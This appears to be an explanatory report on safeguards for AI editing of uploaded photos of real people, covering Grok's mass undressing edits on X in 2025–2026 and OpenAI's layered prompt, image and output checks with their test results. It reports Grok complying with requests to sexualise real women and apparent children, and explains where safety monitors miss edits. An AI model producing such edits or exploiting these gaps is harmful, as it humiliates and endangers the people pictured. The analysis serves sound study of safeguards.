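# Safeguards when users upload photos of real people for AI image editing

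## How AI photo editing works and why blocking names is not enough

A user of an AI image editor uploads a photo, types an instruction in ordinary words, such as "replace the background with a beach", and gets back an altered version, usually in under a minute. This is called instruction-based editing. It is a form of image-to-image generation, in which a system takes one or more images as input and returns a related or altered image. Because the photo can show anyone, the companies that run these editors use safeguards, which are rules and automatic checks meant to keep edits from harming the person pictured. The harmful edits that have drawn the most attention are undressing edits, which make a clothed person appear nude or in revealing clothing. Users of the chatbot Grok made many of them on the social network X in 2025 and 2026.

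Three of the main editors are built into chatbots. ChatGPT uses Images 2.6, released on November 4, 2026. OpenAI counted 4 billion images a week across its products, a total that includes images of every kind (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Gemini's editor runs on Google's Nano Banana 3, which began reaching users aged 18 and over on December 8, 2026 (Keverenge, *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*, 2026). Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, has used Imagine Image 2.0 since August (iClarified, *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok*, 2026).

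Companies replace these versions quickly. OpenAI went from Images 2.0 in April to 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November. Google began moving its separate editing app, Google Pics, to Nano Banana 2.1 on November 16 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*), and version 3 arrived three weeks later. A safety test from spring 2026 will often describe software that its maker has already replaced.

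### One photo, from upload to result

A harmless request might come from a man who has a good holiday portrait of his sister on a hotel terrace and wants the editor to replace the parking lot behind her with the sea.

A request to edit a photo can contain very little information. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) printed a complete request to OpenAI's model, which consisted of one sentence asking for a raccoon scientist to study a chart, the chart's web address, and the model's name. A man editing his sister's portrait would supply the portrait in place of the chart. Nothing in the request would record who she is, how old she is, or whether she knows that he is editing her picture.

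The service checks the user's instruction, the uploaded photo and the finished image against its policy. In some products, a language model also works on the instruction before any image appears. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the "thinking mode" added with Images 2.0 can search the web and use reasoning to turn a basic prompt into a more developed picture.

The software then turns both inputs into numbers. It splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. In a typical design, an encoder divides the photo into small patches and computes numbers for each one that capture its colours, its edges and some of what it depicts. A few of those patches cover the sister's face. Their numbers don't include her name, but they capture the spacing of her eyes and the line of her jaw, which is enough for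 the model to produce a picture of her.

The model must then make the requested change and keep everything else the same. Once the image has passed the last check, the service usually adds a provenance mark (metadata or an invisible watermark showing that AI made or altered the image) and returns the result.

### Diffusion, autoregression and inpainting

Diffusion and autoregressive generation are two ways of producing an image. Either can use inpainting, which limits where the new image may differ from the old one.

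To build a diffusion model, engineers take real pictures, add random noise to them, and train a network to estimate the noise. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the noisy version at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At t = 0 there is practically only picture, and at the last step practically only noise. To generate an image from text, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the text steering each estimate.

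A simple way to edit a photo with a diffusion model is to add noise until the photo is only partly obscured, then have the model remove the noise while following the new instruction. Suppose a user wants to replace the parking lot behind their sister with the sea. A little noise leaves the parking lot in place, but adding enough to replace it may also turn the sister into a different woman of about the same build. Many diffusion editors reduce this problem by also giving the network the clean photo as a reference at every step.

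An autoregressive model builds the image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. It predicts each new piece from the photo, the text and all the pieces so far:

P(image) = P(piece 1 | photo, text) × P(piece 2 | piece 1, photo, text) × …

OpenAI made this change in March 2025. Its previous generator, DALL·E 3, was a diffusion model that ChatGPT called as a separate tool, while its successor, 4o image generation, was an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT's own network, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). "Native" generation means that one network handles both the conversation and the pictures. OpenAI trained the model on images and text together so that it would learn how images relate to each other as well as to language. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes how details of an uploaded photo enter the model's context,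 the material it draws on while generating. This matters for likeness because a chat model that has to describe the sister in words to a separate image program can pass on only something like "a woman in her thirties with dark curly hair", which fits millions of people.

It is hard to tell how closely today's editors follow either method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the model's training data and safeguards but not its architecture.

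Inpainting regenerates one marked region of an image and keeps the rest. In its plainest form the software combines two pictures with a mask m, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it:

result = m × new image + (1 − m) × original

If the mask covers only the parking lot, the software copies the sister's face from the original pixel for pixel, so it does not change. Users once had to paint the mask by hand. Keverenge wrote that Nano Banana 3 can find an object's boundary from a tap, a doodle or a few words. Grok's editor has a wand and a segmentation tool for the same job, according to IT之家's *全球第二：马斯克SpaceXAI推出Imagine Image 2.0* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

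Everything the model puts inside the region is made up. Google's model can remove a person from a photo and fill in the wall behind them, even though the photo doesn't show that part of the wall. The photo doesn't show the body under a person's clothes either, so an undressing edit joins a made-up body to a real face.

### Why the face now survives

AI photo editors used to struggle to keep people recognisable. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, an early test of Images 2.5, found that model much better than its predecessor at preserving the likeness of people and pets. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (2026) says the tool can edit a photo "without turning you into someone else." Google's *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) similarly advertises consistent characters and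 edits that hold up over several rounds.

The mechanics above partly explain this. A model that can use the original face throughout generation has less to fill in, and a mask can exclude the face from the edit entirely. Developers have presumably also trained models to preserve likeness, since customers ask for it, though they publish little about how.

The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the unanimous agreement about it suggests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that subjects "look more recognizable" but gives no measurement of this. The tasks that Axios described involved a cat, a friend's tattoo and a logo. Still, there is little doubt about the direction of change, and OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 warns that, without safeguards, the model's added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual ones.

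The accurate likeness that makes the brother's picture worth printing would also make a malicious edit of his sister believable to her colleagues. Older editors got faces wrong, which gave the people in photos some accidental protection. This protection was never complete, because even a poor likeness can humiliate someone if a caption or an account name identifies them. Newer models have removed much of it and made editing quick. OpenAI gives six seconds as the shortest time for a low-quality image from the faster of its two 2.6 models for developers.

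### What a name filter can do

Developers had an easier problem with text-to-image generation, which starts from words alone. A model trained on thousands of captioned photos of a film star learns to associate the star's name with the star's face, so users usually get the face by typing the name. A filter can check each request against a list of famous names and refuse any that match. It will make mistakes, such as refusing a request about a private person who shares a star's name, but it targets the usual way of producing the likeness. In this period, OpenAI used technical measures meant to stop DALL·E from producing any image of a public figure.

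Private people hardly needed a name filter. Someone who typed the name of an accountant in Leeds got an invented face, because the training data contained few or no captioned pictures of that accountant.

An uploaded photo supplies the likeness, so the user doesn't need to type a name and the model doesn't need to have encountered the person before. The brother's instruction, for example, mentions a parking lot and the sea but no name. A harmful instruction may also contain nothing that a word filter would stop, because its meaning depends on what the photo shows. With one clear photo, a user can depict the accountant in Leeds, whom a text-to-image model could not depict, as easily as the film star. Most people have several such photos online.

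A longer list of blocked names would not fix this. Nobody keeps a list of all private individuals, and even with one, the filter would have no name in the request to look up. A service could compare faces instead, using face embeddings (lists of numbers that represent faces so that software can match them). That can work for a few thousand celebrities, but covering everyone would require a biometric database of the whole population, which would itself raise serious privacy concerns.

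OpenAI moved away from name-based rules at about the time its editor began accepting photos. At the March 2025 launch, the company stopped blocking adult public figures just for being public figures, let them opt out, and gave them the same safeguards it had written for uploaded photos of people. It also set tighter limits, especially on nudity and graphic violence, for any conversation that contained images of real people, whoever they were.

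### Four questions for every upload

When a request doesn't name anyone, a safeguard has to rely on the photo, the instruction and any information the service has about the user. It has to determine whether the photo shows a real person, whether that person is a child, what the edit would do to them, and whether they agreed to it.

It is usually easy to tell that a snapshot shows a real person. It is harder with other uploads, which include paintings, film stills, dolls and AI-generated faces, because a good synthetic portrait can look exactly like a photo. Age is harder still to judge. Nothing visible reliably separates a girl of seventeen from a woman of nineteen, but the rules for minors and adults are very different.

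The effect of an edit depends on both the photo and the words. Keverenge gives changing the colour of someone's clothing as an example of a useful precise edit. An undressing edit works on the same part of the picture, so a check based only on the selected region could not tell the two apart. A check based only on the words would miss what the photo contributes.

A photo does not show whether the person in it agreed to an edit. A woman editing her own beach photo and a former partner editing the same photo may upload identical files with identical instructions. No classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), however accurate, can distinguish those requests from the image and instructions alone. The service must either learn about consent some other way or write rules that do not depend on it. The law and every major provider's policy ban sexual images of children regardless of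 anyone's consent. Most services assume an adult consents to having the background of their photo replaced.

### Precision, recall and over-refusal

Developers and outside testers use a few standard measures to describe how well a check performs. Suppose a service receives 1,000 photos, 100 of which show a child, and its classifier flags 120 as showing one. Of those 120, 90 show a child and 30 show adults.

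Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of items the classifier should have flagged that it did flag, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The classifier treated the other ten children as adults.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the provider's own policy allows. If this service's policy bars all edits of children but allows all 900 requests that involve adults, and the service refuses whatever the classifier flags, it wrongly refuses 30 of the 900, or 3.3%. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it barred every edit of a photorealistic child, so refusing a parent who wanted a new background for a school portrait would not have counted as over-refusal.

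Precision also depends on the mix of photos. If the same classifier checks 1,000 uploads and only ten show a child, it still finds 90% of the children, which is nine, and still wrongly flags 3.3% of the adults, which is now 33. Precision drops from 75% to 21%, although the classifier is no worse. Precision measured on a test set with a high share of children can therefore be much higher than the precision users of the service experience.

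Stricter checks generally raise both recall and over-refusal. In 2025, for example, OpenAI published results from thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get round its safeguards. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the automatic blocks, raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts that reflected everyday use, the extra layer barely changed either score, and over-refusal stayed below 1%. Those prompts were text only, however, so the result does not show how often the editor would refuse the brother's photo of his sister.

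## The undressing edits on X and the limits that followed

In late December 2025, X began letting people edit photos that other users had posted, without needing the consent of the people pictured. Anyone could reply to a post, tag the chatbot's public account (@Grok), and describe a change. The account then posted the altered picture publicly, according to *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit filed against xAI in January.

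xAI already had a separate app for making images and video, which dated from August. That app put some friction in the way of using real photos, as Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) noted. On X the post supplied the photo, and the reply carried the result to much the same audience.

On 24 December, Musk encouraged people to try the new feature, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). Requests to undress people had been growing all month, and they rose sharply after 31 December, when he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot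 Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that used data from an analytics company.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, was one of the people affected. On New Year's Eve, she posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she had assumed Grok would refuse, but it complied. When she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions.

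### Counting requests and counting images

Reuters made one of the few counts based on requests. On 2 January, it reviewed the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, and counted 102 attempts to make people in photos appear to be wearing bikinis (*Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, carried by Aaj English TV, 2026). Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, together a little over a quarter. Grok did not necessarily refuse the other 74, because most of the requests had vanished from X within 90 minutes and Reuters could not always establish the outcome. Ten minutes on one day is also too small a sample to extrapolate from.

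*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers a larger collection of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok and 20,000 images that the account generated, all from 25 December to 1 January. Most of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those the user was replying to someone else's post. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify the images. It found people in 94% of them, and 55% of the images with people showed someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar fractions. Only 6% of the images showed a public figure whom the model recognised, so a filter for famous names or faces would not have protected most of the people pictured.

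*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid et al., 2026) turns that 55% into a claim about requests, stating that independent audits found that over half of image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them. The two studies it cites, one by Bouchaud and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, both counted finished images. Those counts leave out requests that Grok refused, and they include images generated from text alone and photos of people who were already wearing swimwear.

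Bouchaud examined the requests only to estimate that at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image and to draw a word cloud in which "bikini" and "remove" were prominent. Some of the confusion may have started at AI Forensics, whose later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 posts as prompts for images. The audit found that more than half of the sampled @Grok images with people in them showed someone in very little clothing. The share of edit requests that sought to undress someone could be higher or lower than that.

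The most quoted figure is the CCDH's estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. The CCDH then scaled these up to the total:

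12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3,000,000

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X. The sample is large, so chance could shift the first figure by only about 30,000 either way (95% range). The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors, and the children's figure depends on judging age from appearance.

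The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects how to read its estimate more than its sampling does. It counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids, which would include Musk's own bikini picture. The group did not look at the prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of invented ones, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It also did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. Three million is a fair estimate of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but we don't know how many of those images were undressing edits.

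Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure with a narrower method. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. According to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, the researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours and classed 85% of its images as sexually suggestive or nudifying. That was about 6,700 an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes. The shares differ because the definitions and dates differ, but by any of them, sexualised pictures were a main use of the feature.

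### Three limits and where they applied

Users could reach Grok through its account on X, a Grok tab inside X, and a separate app and website. The limits X introduced in January 2026 did not apply equally to all of these.

| Limit | @Grok account | Grok tab inside X | Separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers only (9 January) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| No edits of real people into revealing clothing (14 January) | Yes, worldwide | Not mentioned | No |
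| Location block on images of real people in bikinis or underwear (14 January) | Where illegal | Where illegal | Not mentioned |

On 9 January the Grok account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. X said this would improve accountability, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and in theory a subscriber with a credit card on file is easier to trace. The limit reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had continued at the same pace, output would have fallen by about 78%.

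But a paywall doesn't change what an edit does to the person in the photo. A subscriber could still request on 10 January an edit that had worked on 8 January, and the web version stayed free, as Futurism (2026) noted. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing an offender only helps after the image has been made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose photos users had sexualised, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". The paywall also took the tool away from non-paying users who wanted harmless edits, such as a new background for a family photo.

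**The revealing-clothing rule.** X's safety team announced the second limit on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X had taken measures to stop @Grok from allowing "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", including for paying users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* took this to mean that nobody, in any country, could use the account to alter a real person's photo to show them in revealing clothing. Read literally, the wording might cover only photos of people who are already in bikinis.

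Of the three, this was the only limit aimed worldwide at the edit itself, and the evidence suggests that it, or something like it, worked on the @Grok account. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of @Grok's images at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January, though the brief gives no sample size for those two days. X published its statement only on the evening of the 14th, which makes the cause of the drop less certain, but it may have switched the measure on before announcing it. The subscriber limit seems a less likely cause, because it would have lowered the share only if subscribers had been asking for different things from everyone else. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. An image can humiliate someone whether or not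 a rule about "revealing clothing" covers what they are shown wearing.

The rule did not apply to the separate app or the website, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics reported that on 20 January Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals. It had also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) in late January that people were still producing images of her through the app and website, and that these were still circulating on X. Images made in private do not have the automatic audience that caused much of the harm on X, but anyone with the file can post it afterwards.

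On the same day, Musk described a further rule in a post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). He wrote that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". To follow that rule, the software has to recognise which portraits are synthetic.

**Blocking by location.** X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever that is illegal. This applied "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", so it covered the Grok tab as well. Blocking by location lets a company obey one country's law without changing the product elsewhere, but the protection depends on where the person editing the photo is. A British block doesn't protect someone in Leeds if the person altering their photo is in a country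 with no such law, and the result may still be visible in Leeds.

The block also covers only what local law prohibits. AI Forensics observed that many laws cover only "sexually explicit" images, so a bikini edit may well be legal where a nude one is a crime. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether on 10 and 11 January. After X's announcement, Malaysia's communications minister said regulators had found the company's steps "not done in totality", according to Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026).

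Suspending accounts is a more targeted measure. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* analysed data from X for 7 January and found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. It identified at least partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. India said that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after its complaints. Removal was patchy elsewhere. In the CCDH's sample, 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on 15 January, and some images could still be viewed at their direct addresses after the posts were gone.

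### How the companies explained it

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that the chatbot's own account had posted, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post is weak evidence of what the company thought, because a model generates the account's text. xAI itself replied to reporters, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk and an X spokesperson both put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk also said he knew of "literally zero" child abuse images made with Grok, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*.

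By November the company's account was more detailed. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said that people had made such material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had acted promptly to tighten them. The spokesperson added that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards, but gave no error rates.

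The part about circumvention does not fit what happened on X at the turn of the year. AI Forensics and the users whose requests Reuters counted both found that simple, direct requests were enough. Circumvention may better describe later misuse, when there were more safeguards to get around. As for promptness, the subscriber limit came sixteen days after Musk first promoted the feature, and the rule on revealing clothing came five days after that.

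### Changes up to December 2026

xAI merged with SpaceX early in the year and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Michigan Public (2026). Its successor companies are now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. X has added a setting with which people can block some edits of their own photos, and Grok's image model has changed since the January audits.

Problems continued after the January limits. In April, after an NBC report, X's safety team said it prohibits using its tools "to undress real people". In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women hosted on Grok's website, and the platforms then quietly took them down, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Journalists' tests, including a controlled one by Reuters, also produced sexualised images after the limits. Virginia and Oregon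 sued the companies on 23 November, and Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before filing, Popular AI reported.

It is unclear how much of what X introduced in January remains in its original form. The November statement says that Grok's protections are designed to refuse any request for "explicit images of minors or real people". It mentions neither subscriptions nor location blocks, and "explicit" is narrower than "revealing". An edit that puts a clothed colleague in a bikini falls under the January rule but may not fall under the November description, depending on what the company means by "explicit".

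## The checks between upload and finished image

The November statement about Grok mentioned two checks, one on the prompt and one on the finished image. Both are part of what companies call a safety stack, the set of checks a service runs before, during and after making an image. OpenAI's is the best documented, because the company has described its parts and some of their failures in a series of system cards.

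OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, the current version. The test results for 2.0 and 2.5 are for earlier versions, and 2.6 may do better or worse.

### Four chances to stop an edit

Before a request reaches the image model, a language model refuses it if it violates OpenAI's policy. Refusing at this stage uses little compute because the service hasn't yet made a picture. This is also the best stage to consider what people write about their purpose. Suppose the man with the hotel portrait had explained that he wanted to embarrass his sister at work. The finished picture might look like any other snapshot, so only his words would reveal the problem.

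Requests that pass go to the image system, where a safety reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, reads all the text and every uploaded image together and judges them against a content policy. If any input breaks the policy, the system doesn't generate anything. A text check can't replace this step, because a request to sharpen a photo can have the same wording whether the photo shows a garden or a naked ex-partner. A service can also use this step to check whether an upload shows people, including children.

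Companies often use dedicated classifiers to detect images of child abuse. On 16 November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one that it offers free to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). With 52 flags for every 100 before, each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be right. The comparison is much less informative about recall, because both tools could be missing the same images.

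Outside testers measured other things. At fal, which tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Even partial figures like these are unusual. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images. All these results describe the classifier alone, not its performance inside an image editor.

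An edit can also be harmful when the photo and the instruction are each acceptable on their own. For example, a request to change an outfit to swimwear is routine for a photo of a shop mannequin but forbidden for a photo of a pupil in school uniform. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 therefore lists a safeguard that analyzes the uploaded images and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. The card's detailed description doesn't cover this analysis separately, so the monitor probably does it while screening the inputs. OpenAI did not report how well the analysis works on its own.

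Finally, the monitor inspects the finished image before the user gets it. This can catch things nobody asked for, such as more bare skin than the instruction called for. Developers can sometimes see which check blocked a request. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had asked for six images and received none. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The user thought the developer service was refusing things that ChatGPT would produce. A single complaint can't establish that, but the message does show that the last check can block a request that passed the earlier ones.

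The output check can also miss an undressing edit if it has only the finished image. A convincing picture of a woman in a bikini looks like a holiday photo, even if she was wearing a coat in the original. To catch the edit, the monitor needs the original, or at least the instruction, alongside the result. OpenAI says the monitor checks the final image but doesn't specify what it can compare that image with.

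OpenAI also reviews conversations after the fact and runs additional evaluations for categories involving minors. ChatGPT now interrupts users with a warning when they try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America, it then removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and it may close the account or report the user to the authorities after repeated violations.

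### What changed from GPT-4o to Images 2.6

OpenAI had most of these parts in March 2025, when it launched 4o image generation. According to its addendum, the chat model could refuse a request, text and image classifiers could block the inputs, and a reasoning monitor and classifiers for child abuse material checked the output. The main change since then is how much of the work goes to models that reason about a written policy.

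An ordinary classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to label new examples and train the classifier again. A reasoning model can read the rules when it makes a decision, so the company can edit them without retraining the model. OpenAI trained an internal model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks and teaching it to explain them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. However, reasoning takes more time and computing power than ordinary classification.

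This flexibility would have been useful on X in January, when Grok had begun to ignore most bikini requests but still put women in leotards. With a reasoning model, a company could try to block those edits too by adding a line to the policy. The company would still have to test whether the model applied the new line reliably.

By Images 2.0, in April 2026, the reasoning model was checking the inputs as well as the outputs. Three things are new in the September card for 2.5: language models replaced the safety classifiers that had made the early refusals, OpenAI described the monitor as trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as policy, and it added the combined analysis of photo and prompt to its list of safeguards. It is hard to tell how much of this was new engineering, because the monitor in 2.0 already received both the text and the images and may have been analyzing them together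 before OpenAI listed that as a separate protection.

According to OpenAI, Images 2.6 followed in November with more precise editing and short animations (GIFs). Animations make the last check harder because one bad frame is enough to cause harm.

### How much the layers overlap

The Images 2.0 card contains the best evidence on why a service would run several checks. OpenAI generated 3,112 images in the standard mode from prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements per image, found that 685 broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 images each check would have stopped.

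Of the 685 images, the image layer caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt layer caught 529 (77.2%). Both layers caught 469, only the image layer caught 129, and only the prompt layer caught 60. Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

If the two layers made unrelated mistakes, they would both have missed about 20:

(87 ÷ 685) × (156 ÷ 685) × 685 ≈ 20

The actual figure of 27 suggests that images that got past one layer were also somewhat harder for the other to catch. The second layer still helped a great deal, since 87 forbidden pictures would have reached the user with the image layer alone.

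In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, 6.7% of images (464 of 6,944) broke the policy, compared with 22% in standard mode. The combined checks caught only 87.5% of those 464 images. OpenAI attributes the lower violation rate to training that teaches the model to turn a hostile request into a safe picture. That training probably removed many of the obvious cases and left a higher share of difficult ones for the checks. Undetected violations made up almost the same share of all generated images in both modes, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode.

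The grader in this test is also an AI model. If it misses the same unsafe images as the monitor, the test counts those images as safe, and the true recall could be lower than 96.1%. OpenAI also did not separately measure the screening of uploaded photos, which matters at least as much for editing as the screening of text.

### The Images 2.5 results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system and sorted the outcomes into three groups: the user got a safe image, the system blocked the request or the picture, or the user would have seen an unsafe image. It ran the same set of adversarial prompts on both versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and on Images 2.0. The table shows how often each model would have shown an unsafe image.

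| Test prompts | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| "Other", including compromising depictions of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The sexual-content row appears to show that Sunburst cut failures by three quarters. OpenAI did not print the number of prompts in that category, but all nine of its published percentages fit a set of 193. In that case, Sunburst failed once, Flare twice and Images 2.0 four times:

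1 ÷ 193 = 0.52%

2 ÷ 193 = 1.04%

4 ÷ 193 = 2.07%

These numbers are very small for a comparison. If the prompts were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% range would be almost zero to nearly 3% for Sunburst and about 0.6% to a little over 5% for Images 2.0.

OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided as the observed one would be if each outcome were a coin toss. If Sunburst's one failure came on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, three prompts remain on which only Images 2.0 failed, and the chance is 2 × (½)³, or 25%. If Sunburst failed on a different prompt, the chance is 37.5%. Both are above the usual 5% threshold for significance, and OpenAI found no significant difference in unsafe images shown for any category.

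This test could not have shown a significant improvement on sexual content. Even if Sunburst had never failed, four failures against zero would give 12.5%, which misses the threshold. Images 2.0 would have needed at least six failures for a flawless Sunburst result to pass. The results are compatible with a real improvement, but they would look much the same if the two models were equally safe.

In the sexual category, the system blocked 89.1% of prompts, and Sunburst answered only 10.4% with a safe image. For violence, 16.3% were blocked and 83.1% resulted in safe images. Protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on the checks around the model, and much less on the model steering the request towards something harmless, so little protection would remain if those checks stopped working.

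None of these figures covers only edits of real people. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" and "image-based requests" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. The percentages for that category are consistent with a set of a little over 900 prompts, on which Sunburst failed about 15 times. Anywhere from none to all of those failures could have been edits that undressed a real person. Such edits might also fall under sexual content, and OpenAI did not say what share of the prompts in either category came with a photo.

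### Why 1.09% is not the everyday failure rate

OpenAI wrote the test prompts to break its rules, so the results don't apply to ordinary edits, such as putting the sea behind someone's sister in a photo. The number of unsafe images in ordinary use depends on how many people make requests like those in the test, which the test can't measure.

At OpenAI's reported 4 billion images a week, the number of unsafe images depends heavily on how many requests are as hostile as the test prompts. If one image in 100,000 came from such a request, there would be 40,000 of these requests a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 440 unsafe images. If the share were one in 1,000, about 44,000 would get through. Both shares are hypothetical.

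The rate could also differ in real use. A determined person may reword a request after a refusal, which a fixed set of prompts does not test. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts. Many people who want an abusive edit may ask for it bluntly, as they did on X, and blunt requests should be easier to stop.

The cards for 2.0 and 2.5 also do not report how often the stack blocks harmless edits by mistake. In 2025 OpenAI published scores for over-refusal next to its safety scores. Without such a measure, a low failure rate is hard to interpret, because a system that refused every request would show no unsafe images.

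### What Google and xAI have described

The two checks in the November statement about Grok roughly match OpenAI's first and last checks. The word "prompt" in the statement may or may not include the uploaded photo. The statement also did not mention checking the photo and the instruction together, which is the check most relevant to undressing edits.

xAI had a written rule well before it made that statement. Its acceptable use policy from 2025 prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The policy was in force at the turn of the year, when @Grok was carrying out simple requests to undress women. Many of the bikini pictures may not have counted as pornographic under that wording, but a usage policy in any case only tells users what they may not do. It does not stop the software from doing it.

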